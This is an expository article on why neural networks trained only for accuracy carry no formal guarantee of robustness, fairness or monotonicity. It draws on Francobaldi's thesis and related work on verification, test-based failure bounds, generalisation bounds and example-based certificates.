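# Why neural networks trained only for accuracy carry no formal guarantee of robustness, fairness or other properties

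## What does it mean to guarantee that a network is robust or fair?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training program sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use neural networks to recognise traffic signs, screen job applicants and predict when a machine will break down, and they usually judge a network by how often its predictions are right. They often want it to meet other requirements too. A traffic-sign classifier should give the same answer if someone slightly alters the image, and a hiring model should treat equally qualified applicants alike, whatever their race. Computer scientists call such a requirement a property, and researchers increasingly study whether anyone can be sure that a network has it.

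*SMILE*, Francobaldi's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, argues that purely data-driven AI is "inherently unable to formally guarantee the satisfaction of additional properties", meaning any properties beyond statistical accuracy. It gives three reasons. Training aims only at prediction quality, the data are often scarce and noisy, and the training algorithms are heuristic, so they look for a good solution with no assurance of finding the best one. The abstract mentions only the data and the algorithms, while the introduction lists the training objective first. Better data and better algorithms are conceivable, but neither would change that objective. *SMiLE*, a conference paper on the same method by Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), makes the milder claim that data-driven methods "have difficulties" in providing such guarantees.

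A "purely data-driven" network is trained only for prediction quality. The term excludes networks whose designers added a penalty for unfair outputs, chose an architecture that can only produce monotone functions, or corrected the outputs afterwards. It also excludes networks whose designers added rotated images to the training data to make the answers insensitive to rotation, which Francobaldi counts as a way of enforcing a property.

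A network trained only for accuracy may well be monotone or fair, but Francobaldi argues that there is no guarantee of either, because nothing in the training proves it.

Guarantees matter most where even a rare failure can do grave harm, as in robot-assisted surgery, credit scoring and CV sorting, all of which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as high-risk. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*), but it does not require a formal proof. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies these duties from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

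### How a network learns

Francobaldi's argument is set in supervised learning, where each example consists of an input x and a label y. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel or the income and age of a loan applicant. The label is the right answer. The task is called classification if the possible answers form a finite set of classes, and regression if they are numbers on a continuous scale.

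The theory assumes that such pairs come from a probability distribution P, which fixes how often each input turns up and how likely each label is for that input. The aim is a function f with a small expected error:

L_P(f) = average of L(f(x), y) over all pairs (x, y) drawn from P

Here L is a loss function, which measures how far a prediction lies from the label. The squared difference is a common choice for regression. Nobody knows P, however, so nobody can compute this average. What people do have is a dataset of N examples, and they minimise the training loss instead:

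L_D(f) = (1/N) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(x_N), y_N)]

Developers also hold back some examples as a test set, and the error on those estimates the expected error. Neither the training loss nor the test error contains a term for robustness or fairness. If two networks make the same predictions on the training examples, they have the same training loss, even if one is monotone and the other is not.

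The function f itself is a chain of simple steps. A single artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice of that function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer consists of many neurons side by side, and a network consists of layers in sequence, so that layer l computes

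x⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾ x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

from the output of the layer before it. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. In a classifier it produces one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. The entries of all the W's and b's together are the weights, written θ.

Training means finding a good θ, and the standard method is mini-batch gradient descent. It starts from some initial weights, often random ones, and then repeats a short loop:

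1. Take a small batch of training examples and compute the network's average loss on them.
2. Compute the gradient g of that loss, meaning the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. The procedure for doing this efficiently is backpropagation.
3. Move the weights a small step the other way: θ ← θ − ηg, where η is the step size.

An epoch is one pass through all the training data, and training usually runs for many epochs. A larger batch gives a more exact gradient but makes each step slower. Popular variants such as Adam also adapt the step size during training. For a network with hidden layers, the loss is not bowl-shaped in θ, so a downhill path may not end at the lowest point. Francobaldi calls the algorithm heuristic in this sense.

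### Writing a requirement down

To prove that a network has a property, somebody first has to state the property exactly. Francobaldi uses one general form:

for all x₁, …, x_k in the input space: Q(x₁, …, x_k) implies R(f(x₁), …, f(x_k))

Q is a condition on the inputs and R is a condition on the outputs. A counterexample is a choice of inputs for which Q is true and R is false. One counterexample refutes the property, even if the property holds for millions of other inputs.

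Four common requirements follow. In them, S stands for a chosen set of features and N for all the others. People choose the tolerances δ and ε, and ‖·‖ measures distance, for instance as the largest change in any one feature.

| Property | Q, on the inputs | R, on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ | ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ ε |
| Individual fairness (S = protected features) | ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ, measured on N only | ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ ε |
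| Monotonicity, non-increasing (S = chosen features) | x₁ ≥ x₂ on S, x₁ = x₂ on N | f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) |
| Output safety limit | x lies in a stated region | f(x) lies in a stated region |

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates robustness with adaptive cruise control. The system should not brake hard in one traffic situation and accelerate in a nearly identical one.

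Individual fairness is the same formula with the protected features left out of the distance. If a man and a woman with the same qualifications and experience apply for a job, they are identical under Q because sex does not count towards the distance. R then limits how far their scores may differ.

Monotonicity suits the prediction of a machine's remaining life, because more hours of use should never raise the estimate if everything else is equal. Without that condition, the rule would also apply to machines with different histories. If two such machines had the same hours, neither estimate could be higher than the other, so the network's estimate could depend only on the hours.

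The simplest safety limit is a range for the output. For example, a recommended dose of medicine must stay within safe bounds for every patient. Other limits apply only in certain situations. In Francobaldi's example, a flight controller should turn left if another aircraft approaches from the right.

### One run or two, here or everywhere

One run of the network is enough to expose a dose outside the safe range, but revealing a violation of monotonicity takes a comparison of two runs, because no single output is wrong on its own. Francobaldi calls properties of one run "trace" properties and those that compare several runs "relational"; much of the literature calls the relational ones hyperproperties. *CertiFair* (2022), a paper on proving networks fair, makes the same distinction by noting that one altered input can refute robustness around a known example, while refuting individual fairness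 takes a pair of inputs. To check a property that compares two runs, a verifier, which is a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, has to reason about two copies of the network at once.

Properties also differ in how much of the input space they cover. A local property refers to particular data points. For example, local robustness at an image x₀ requires every image within distance δ of x₀ to get the same class as x₀. A global property covers the whole input space. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that this difference affects how many runs of the network are needed to check a counterexample. When x₀ is fixed, its class is known in advance, so one run on a nearby image shows whether that image is a counterexample. If x₀ can vary, the check again needs two runs, one for each image.

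Most verification research has dealt with local robustness, which leaves most possible inputs uncovered. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose someone proved that a classifier keeps its answer around every one of those images whenever no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the brightness range. Together, the proofs would cover less than one part in 10⁵⁴³ of the space of possible images. Most of that space is meaningless static that nobody will submit, so the figure overstates the gap. Still, a new digit in unfamiliar handwriting can easily fall outside all 60,000 regions, where the proofs do not apply.

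### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Requiring the same thing globally, so that any two inputs within distance δ must get the same class, is too strong a condition for a classifier, as a short proof shows.

In the digit example, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a classifier that never changes its answer when each pixel changes by at most 0.1 must give every image the same class. No pixel has to change by more than 1 in total to turn any image of a 3 into any image of an 8, so the change can be made in ten equal steps that each alter every pixel by at most 0.1. The answer cannot change at any step, so the 8 gets the same class as the 3. The same argument applies to any two images.

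A smaller δ only makes the walk longer. Letting the tolerance shrink from point to point does not help either, because a function that is constant in some small neighbourhood of every point of a connected space is constant on the whole space. The argument requires connectedness because the walk cannot cross a gap between separate values of a feature, such as yes and no, and a classifier may change its answer there. Where inputs vary continuously, there is a decision boundary between any two classes, and a tiny change can always move an input that is close enough to the boundary across it.

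So a robustness guarantee for a classifier has to be weaker, and there are several options. Fukuda and colleagues, like the table above, bound the change in the class scores and let the class itself switch. The ten-step walk still applies here. If each step may change a score by at most ε, the score can change by at most 10ε between any two images, so a score that has to climb from 0 to 1 needs an ε of at least 0.1. Boetius and Leue describe adding an extra class that means "not robust here" and excusing the network from the requirement wherever it gives that answer. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class, and requires the same class for neighbouring inputs only if the confidence at one of them is above a threshold.

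A network can satisfy each of these guarantees trivially. One that always outputs "not robust here" passes, as does one whose confidence never reaches the threshold. Such a guarantee is useful only if the network is also reasonably accurate.

Francobaldi argues instead for checking the property whenever the network makes a prediction. Each prediction then comes with either a certificate that the property holds around that input or a warning that it may not. Francobaldi considers this the strongest realistic option for strict robustness in classification.

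### Why group fairness does not fit

Much of the public argument about fair algorithms concerns groups, such as whether a model accepts women as often as men. Demographic parity, the simplest version, requires equal acceptance rates across groups, while equalised odds requires equal rates of correct and mistaken acceptance. Neither fits the "for all" form, so Francobaldi excludes both, along with several other kinds of requirement, such as privacy and explainability.

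Suppose a lender's model ignores race and approves everyone with a credit score above 650. In one town, half of the applicants in each racial group score above 650, so the approval rates are equal. In the next town, the shares are 60 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other, so the approval rates differ, even though the model is the same function. No pair of applicants in either town is a counterexample, since any two people with the same score get the same answer. The rates differ because of who applied. An approval rate depends on both the function and the distribution P, while Q and R refer only to the function.

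One could still prove demographic parity for a fully specified distribution, but the proof would apply only as long as the applicants followed that distribution, and nobody can promise that a town's applicants will. The example also shows that guaranteeing individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness, or vice versa.

### A proof, a bound and a score

A formal guarantee that a network is robust or fair is a proof that the property holds for every input in a given set. That set may be the whole input space or only a small region around one image.

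A statistical guarantee is weaker. An example is "with 99 per cent confidence, at most one in a thousand inputs drawn from this distribution breaks the property." It allows some failures and applies only to inputs from that distribution. This is good enough for many purposes, but it is less reassuring when the failures cluster in the situations that matter or when an attacker chooses the inputs.

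A test score is weaker still, because it covers only the results on one finite sample. It becomes a statistical guarantee only when someone adds a bound and the assumptions behind it. The usual score counts correct predictions, so it does not measure the property at all. Francobaldi's thesis uses the term "statistical guarantees" more loosely, for methods that merely satisfy the property on some percentage of test examples.

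A network small enough to check by hand makes the distinction concrete. Let x be a machine's hours of use, in thousands, anywhere from 0 to 2. The network has two ReLUs and predicts wear:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Predicted wear should never go down as the hours go up. Suppose every machine in the training and test data has run for less than a thousand hours, and its true wear is exactly x. The network computes f(x) = x on all of them, so the training loss is zero and the test score is perfect. A statistical guarantee for machines from the same source would also be sound. But the pair (1, 2) is a counterexample to the requirement, since f(1) = 1 while f(2) = 0, which means the network predicts no wear for the oldest machine.

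Changing the 2 in front of the second ReLU to ½ gives a network that makes the same predictions on all the data, and so gets the same scores, but is monotone. Its slope is 1 below a thousand hours and ½ above, and a continuous function whose slope is positive on every piece never decreases. Checking these two slopes proves monotonicity for infinitely many pairs of machines, which testing any number of machines under a thousand hours could not do.

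## Would perfect data and perfect training be enough?

Francobaldi argues that even ideal data and training would not be enough for a formal guarantee. A network that predicts wear can go wrong on old machines if all its data come from young ones, and the obvious remedy is to collect data from old machines too. But suppose that the data are clean and plentiful and represent both the task and the property well, and that gradient descent finds a global optimum, meaning weights that give the lowest possible training loss. The network would still have only statistical guarantees in the region that the data cover, and none outside it.

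Even perfect data and perfect training would not guarantee a property such as robustness, for two reasons. The loss does not include the property, and the property must also hold for inputs that are not in the data. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) concludes from the second reason that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone. That is a little too strong, since a network trained only on data may happen to be robust, even though the data cannot show it.

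### A dip between the data points

Take eleven examples, x = 0, 1, …, 10, each with the label y = x. There is no noise, and the output should never fall as x rises. Network A computes x, which is correct everywhere. Network B computes x − T(x), where T is a triangular bump of height 3 and width w, centred at 4.5:

T(x) = (6/w) · [ReLU(x − 4.5 + w/2) − 2·ReLU(x − 4.5) + ReLU(x − 4.5 − w/2)]

All three ReLUs are zero to the left of the bump, and so is T. The first ReLU switches on at x = 4.5 − w/2, and T climbs with slope 6/w until it reaches 3 at x = 4.5. The second ReLU switches on there and reverses the slope, so T falls back to zero at x = 4.5 + w/2. The third then switches on and keeps T at zero. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) uses the same shape, which it calls a hat function, to show how rich a class of functions small ReLU networks can produce.

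If w is at most 1, the bump fits between 4 and 5, so B gives the right answer on all eleven examples. Both networks have a training loss of zero, the lowest possible squared loss. Both are therefore global optima, and even a perfect training algorithm could return B instead of A. Yet B is not monotone, because its output falls from 4 at x = 4 to 1.5 at x = 4.5.

A test might be expected to expose B. If the test inputs are spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 10, B's mean squared error is the average of T² over that interval:

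(1/10) · ∫ T(x)² dx = (1/10) · (3² · w/3) = 0.3w

The largest fall in B's output runs from the left edge of the bump to its centre and measures 3 − w/2.

| Width w | Mean squared error | Inputs affected | Largest fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 1% | 2.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.01% | 2.9995 |

As the bump narrows, the error shrinks towards zero while the violation grows slightly. With w = 0.001, a test on a thousand random inputs would miss the bump entirely about nine times out of ten.

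More data would leave less room for the bump, but a narrower bump would always fit between two neighbouring examples. A narrow bump needs steep sides. For w = 0.001 the slope is 6,000, which would take very large weights in a network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network the slopes of successive layers multiply, so five layers that each stretch their input by a factor of 5.7 are enough to reach that slope.

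Accuracy guarantees monotonicity here only if the expected error is exactly zero. A continuous function with zero expected squared error, under a distribution that reaches every part of the interval, must equal x everywhere, so it is monotone. With any error above zero, however small, the function can still fall by nearly 3.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in terms of distributions. It shows that a model's worst error on any single input equals its worst average error under any distribution of inputs. B does very well under the uniform distribution, but if every input were 4.5, its mean squared error would be 9. A formal guarantee has to hold under all distributions, while training and testing usually use only one.

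### When accuracy is enough

In some situations an accurate network must have the property, provided that the correct answers have it too.

If x can only be a whole number from 0 to 10, A and B are the same function. Checking the eleven outputs then proves that both are monotone, because there are no other inputs. This method works for any finite set of inputs, but only if every input is checked, and 100 yes/no features already give about 10³⁰ inputs.

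György and colleagues give an example in which the 100 features are the binary digits of two 50-bit numbers. One rule answers yes if the first number is greater than the second, and another if it is greater or equal. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for about one input in a quadrillion. A network that learned "greater or equal" instead of "greater" would therefore have an almost perfect test score. But it would answer yes whenever a number is compared with itself, which violates the requirement that no number is greater than itself.

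Restricting the type of model can make an exhaustive check unnecessary. If the model has to be a straight line, two of the eleven examples fix it as y = x, so it cannot have a bump. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, point out that m samples determine a polynomial of degree less than m. The eleven examples are therefore enough to fix the model as y = x even if it can be any polynomial of degree up to ten.

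The choice of examples also matters. For linear classifiers with d yes/no features, György and colleagues prove that some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is always enough to recover the exact rule, if the learner places the boundary as far as possible from both classes. With 100 features, that is at most 202 examples out of about 10³⁰ possible inputs. However, the right examples depend on the rule, so whoever picks them must already know it. György and colleagues also expect an ordinary neural network to do very poorly with the same examples, because many other functions would fit them.

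A looser restriction may guarantee one property but not another. Suppose we know that a network's slope never exceeds 2 in either direction. If the network fits the eleven examples exactly, its output must stay between −0.5 and 10.5 over the whole interval, which proves that it respects a safety limit of, say, −1 to 11. But the output could still fall from 4 to 3.5 and then rise to 5 by the next example, so the restriction doesn't prove monotonicity.

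Finally, the property is certain if every function that training can produce has it. For example, a ReLU network is monotone in all its inputs if none of its weights, excluding biases, is negative, because increasing an input then cannot decrease any weighted sum or ReLU output. This proof does not depend on accuracy. It applies before training starts and holds even for a network that predicts badly. Such a network is also not purely data-driven in Francobaldi's sense.

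### When the data agree with the property, and when they conflict with it

The correct labels in the bump example are monotone, so the data and the property never conflict. Francobaldi calls this consistency between property and data, and gives the example of predicting a machine's remaining life, where a monotone network should match reality better than one with a bump. When the two are consistent, enforcing the property can improve accuracy, especially if the data are scarce or noisy.

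Some evidence supports this. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary ReLU networks on tasks where the answer should be monotone in certain features. House prices, for instance, should fall as the local crime rate rises. They then searched for counterexamples around each training example, relabelled them to smooth out the violations, and trained again. The mean squared error fell from 14.37 to 11.66 on house prices, with crime rate as the monotone feature, and from 9.33 to 8.63 on cars' fuel economy, with three monotone features. The results varied between data splits by about as much as the improvement, and accuracy on two classification tasks barely changed, so the benefit may be small. Retraining also removed only 62 per cent of the test counterexamples on average, so it did not guarantee monotonicity.

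Francobaldi uses hiring as an example of a conflict between fitting the data and being fair. Perfectly accurate records of past hiring decisions can still contain the recruiters' prejudices. Suppose that recruiters gave men a score of 70 and women with identical CVs a score of 60, and that the data contain equal numbers of men and women. A network with zero training loss has to reproduce this difference, so the global optimum is unfair. If the network must give both groups the same score, the best score is 65, with a mean squared error of 25. If the fairness requirement tolerates a difference of 2 points, the best scores are 66 and 64, which reduce the error to 16, and any further reduction requires a larger difference.

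Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, found a similar result in data from a Fortune 500 company. They fitted a simple statistical model, not a neural network, to predict which applicants would be hired if the company interviewed them. They estimate that 32 per cent of the applicants the model selected for interview would be hired, compared with 10 per cent of those human recruiters selected. But 4.2 per cent of the model's selections were Black or Hispanic, compared with 9.4 per cent of the recruiters'. Another algorithm, which favoured applicants about whom its predictions were uncertain, raised that share to 24.3 per cent, with an estimated hiring rate of 27 per cent.

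The study shows that a model can get better at predicting hires while a measure of fairness gets worse. These shares are group statistics, so they do not show whether the model treated two equally qualified people differently. They also do not prove that prejudice in the records caused the drop. Li and colleagues suggest that such models favour groups with a proven track record, which could happen even if every past decision had been fair.

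Francobaldi concludes that in cases like hiring, increasing fairness must reduce accuracy. That is true if accuracy means agreement with the biased records, but not necessarily if it means agreement with the truth. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse a model in which qualified members of a disadvantaged group are sometimes wrongly labelled as unqualified. Suppose that 90 per cent of the applicants who look qualified really are, and that biased recruiters reject half of the qualified ones in the disadvantaged group. Only 45 per cent of the applicants in that group who look qualified then have a positive label. The classifier that best fits the data therefore rejects the whole group, even with unlimited data of this kind.

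Blum and Stangl then add an equal opportunity constraint, which requires both groups to have the same acceptance rate among applicants labeled as qualified in the data. They prove that the classifier with the lowest error on the biased data under this constraint is the most accurate one on the true labels. The proof assumes that the groups are equally qualified, that the features are equally informative about both, that the labels are not too noisy and that the advantaged group is large enough. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other distributions, provided the most accurate classifier is itself fair and robust. Nobody can confirm assumptions like these from the biased data alone, so evidence that the groups are equally qualified has to come from another source.

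A property can agree with one dataset and conflict with another. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, meaning that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. If a lender approved only the safest of its high-debt applicants, its records could show fewer defaults at high debt. A network that fitted those records closely would break the rule.

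### Do trained networks look like network B?

For arbitrary functions, it is nearly a truism that eleven points do not determine the function between them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, explains that an architecture that can fit any m points cannot generalise from fewer than m examples without further restrictions, because it could fit all the examples and still output anything on a new input. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* (2019) proves that, for every training set, some of the networks that fit it perfectly learn well and others fail as badly as possible. A simple and efficient algorithm can construct either kind.

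This reasoning casts as much doubt on accuracy as on monotonicity. Yet networks that fit their training data often predict well on new examples, so the result of training cannot be an arbitrary pick from all the functions that fit. The existence of B shows that a low loss does not prove monotonicity, but it does not show that violations are likely. That depends on whether real training produces networks like B.

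Real training does produce networks that are not monotone. Sivaraman and colleagues tried many settings on each of their four datasets and kept the best ordinary network. For each data point, they used a solver to look for a second input that differed only in the monotone features and whose output was in the wrong order. Such an input existed for up to half of the points in the fuel-economy data, and for up to 98 per cent in the worst of the four datasets. These figures count even the slightest reversal. Correcting the predictions to be monotone hardly changed the error on house prices, which went from 14.37 to between 14.02 and 14.19. The reversals near the data were therefore probably common and shallow, unlike the single deep one in B.

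Gaps in the data make the problem worse. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) reports an experiment with noisy samples of the logarithm, a function that always increases. The unconstrained networks were not monotone, and they sometimes behaved unpredictably where data were missing. Beyond the last data point, their predictions depended largely on the noise in the last one or two examples.

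Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a rapidly oscillating function, and it was accurate on average but far off in places. Its average error was 0.0028, while its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as much. Another of their experiments reversed the roles in the bump example. The true function had a narrow spike between two samples, and the trained network passed smoothly over it.

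The experiment closest to ideal conditions is by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre in 500-dimensional space, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The labels had no noise, and the supply of examples was unlimited. After training on 50 million different points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. But the researchers did find errors when they searched by moving along the sphere in the direction that increased the loss. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

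Gilmer and colleagues also trained a narrower model, whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. The boundary between its two classes is always an ellipsoid, which 500 numbers describe except for its orientation. The model is right on every point of both spheres exactly when all 500 numbers lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1, so checking them can prove it correct on infinitely many inputs. When trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the model passed this check. When trained on only a million examples, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the 500 numbers were outside the range.

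In another run, the narrow model started from weights that already classified every point correctly. Training lowered the average loss, but within 1,000 steps the model was making errors again. The loss also falls as the model becomes more confident in correct answers, so greater confidence on most points could lower the average even while the model got a few wrong.

With two dimensions instead of 500, the ReLU network made no errors on the spheres after training on just 100 examples. In tests with 10 to 90 dimensions, the search found no errors either, although this does not prove that there were none.

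## What can a finite number of examples establish?

A clean test on random inputs limits how common errors can be, even though it cannot rule them out. Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently. Each one avoids a failure with probability 1 − p, so the whole test comes out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a clean test would be. Statisticians usually stop believing in luck at 5 per cent, so the largest believable p satisfies

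(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a network passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still, at the 95 per cent confidence level, be as high as 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The confidence level means only that if the rate were above 0.03 per cent, the network would pass fewer than one in twenty sets of 10,000 tests without a failure.

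Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember it when a paper reports no complications. If 100 patients had none, the risk could still be 3 per cent. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million. No number of trials can bring the limit down to zero, as a formal guarantee would require.

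Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a benchmark with 520 harmful prompts. Even if a model passes all 520, it could still fail on 0.57 per cent of similar prompts. A pass is also weak evidence about rarer failures, since a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 per cent chance of passing the whole benchmark, and a model that fails half as often has a 77 per cent chance.

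### What the 3/n rule assumes

The rule assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If the distributions differ, but no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing, so the limit becomes 3k/n. With 10,000 clean tests and k = 20, the limit is 0.6 per cent. An attacker who submits the same bad input every time makes k so large that the limit is useless. In the sphere experiment, for example, 20 million clean tests put the network's failure rate below about 1.5 in ten million, yet a search still found errors.

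The result of an individual fairness test also depends on how the tester draws the pairs of applicants, and the result of a robustness test depends on how the tester perturbs each image. If the tester adds random noise, the limit applies to random noise and not to the worst perturbation an attacker could find.

The tester must also settle on the network and the number of tests in advance. Suppose a developer tries to fix the network after every failure, restarts the test, and stops at the first run of 299 tests without a failure. If the fixes do not help and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent, each run has a 5 per cent chance of having no failures, so the developer has about a 50 per cent chance of getting such a run within 14 attempts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a more cautious approach that Littlewood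 and Wright proposed in 1997 for safety-critical software. The tester still counts the earlier failures and assumes that the fix made no difference.

Developers want to look at test results as they come in and stop when they have seen enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) gives a method that allows this. It bounds the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet, on the view that developers can fix or plan for the kinds they know. The bound holds at all times simultaneously, so developers can check it after every run without invalidating the guarantee. An extension covers known differences between the test tasks and the tasks in use. The guarantee is still statistical, and it depends on the developer recognising each failure and correctly deciding whether it is of a new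 kind.

### Counting the training data as evidence

The 3/n rule does not apply to the examples a network was trained on, because training fitted the weights to them. Generalisation bounds deal with this by covering every function that training might have produced.

The simplest one takes a class of H functions. Any single function with a failure rate above p fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one such function in the class fits them is at most H times as large. Setting H(1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives

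p ≈ (ln H + 3)/n

With H = 1, this is the 3/n rule again. The argument works for any pass-or-fail check, so an example could be a pair of job applicants and a failure could be an unfair difference in their scores.

The number of examples needed grows with the term ln H. A small network with 200,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2^6,400,000 settings, so ln H is about 4.4 million. With 4.4 million examples or fewer, the bound is at least 100 per cent and therefore vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 440 million examples.

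Better bounds replace the count of all settings with a finer measure of complexity. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, prove a very general positive result of this kind, even for weights of unlimited size. For any fixed network architecture in a broad class, there are constants C and K such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on N random examples is within ε of the true accuracy for every setting of the weights at once, provided that

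N ≥ C · (K + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Neither constant depends on the distribution of the data. The technical condition on the architecture roughly excludes functions that oscillate forever, as a sine wave does along the whole number line. The standard parts of modern networks, including ReLU layers and attention, satisfy it. The size of the network and the length of the input must be fixed.

The theorem therefore justifies the basic assumption of machine learning, that performance on enough data carries over to new data. But Kratsios and colleagues do not calculate sharp values of K for particular architectures or claim that training will find good weights. Because ε is squared, ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many examples, and no finite number of examples can achieve ε = 0. The examples must also be independent draws from a distribution that does not change.

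Researchers can now calculate useful bounds even for language models, although the bounds are loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where the loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each word or word fragment. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, and random guessing would give 15.62. With 200,000 calibration examples, the proven limit was 14.84 bits. With 32,000 it was 20.11, which is uninformative because it is higher than the loss from random guessing. *Requential Coding* (2026) obtains bounds from how far a model can be compressed, and these improve as models get larger. All of these bounds limit only the average loss, so a model can satisfy them and still do badly on some inputs.

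### Choosing the examples instead of drawing them

Random examples can be a very inefficient way to expose a fault. The rules "greater" and "greater or equal" on two 50-bit numbers differ only when the numbers are equal, so a single chosen example, comparing a number with itself, tells them apart. But György and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 560 trillion random examples, any learning method has at least a 25 per cent chance of failing to identify one of the two rules.

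Well-chosen examples might therefore prove what random ones cannot. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many examples are needed for such a proof when they are chosen as well as possible. It assumes a finite set of possible inputs, a class of functions that the network might compute, and a target function that it should compute. An input-output certificate is a set of correctly labelled examples such that every function in the class that gets all of them right also gets every other input right. If a network from that class gets the certificate's examples right, it is proved correct on all inputs.

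The size of the smallest certificate depends on the class of functions allowed as well as the target. Two points are enough to identify a straight line when only straight lines are allowed, but eleven points cannot rule out a bump between them when the class also includes curves.

To prove the lower bound, suppose the class contains several wrong functions, which Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call deceivers, and no two of them are wrong on the same input. An example excludes a deceiver only if the deceiver gets it wrong, so each example excludes at most one. If there are more deceivers than examples, at least one deceiver fits every example, and the examples are not a certificate. A certificate for a class with a million such deceivers therefore needs at least a million examples.

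### What one extra gate can do

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis first apply this to threshold circuits, which are close relatives of neural networks. A threshold gate adds up its inputs with weights and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Take any circuit with n yes/no inputs and at most s gates, arranged in at most d layers, where d is at least 2. They build the deceivers by adding one gate:

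1. Choose t of the n inputs and a pattern for them, such as 1, 0, 1.
2. Add a gate that recognises the pattern. It adds the inputs that should be 1, subtracts those that should be 0, and compares the result with the number of 1s in the pattern. For 1, 0, 1 the test is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, and no other values of the three inputs pass it.
3. Connect this gate to the output gate with a weight so large that it outweighs everything else. A positive weight forces the answer 1 whenever the pattern is present, and a negative weight forces 0. Choose the answer that is wrong for at least half of the inputs with that pattern.

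When the pattern is absent, the new gate outputs 0 and the circuit works as before. There are 2ᵗ patterns, and no input contains two of them, so no two of the 2ᵗ deceivers are wrong on the same input. Once the class includes circuits with s + 1 gates, every certificate for any target that the original s gates can compute therefore needs at least 2ᵗ examples. With t = n, a certificate must include every possible input.

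One of their targets accepts an input if exactly one of its n bits is 1 or if all of them are, and two gates can compute it. If the circuit under test has at most two gates, in at most two layers, the smallest certificate has n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 examples, which is 5,152 for 100 bits. If the circuit may have a third gate, the tester has to check all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10³⁰. This is true even when the circuit has only two gates, as long as the tester can't rule out a third.

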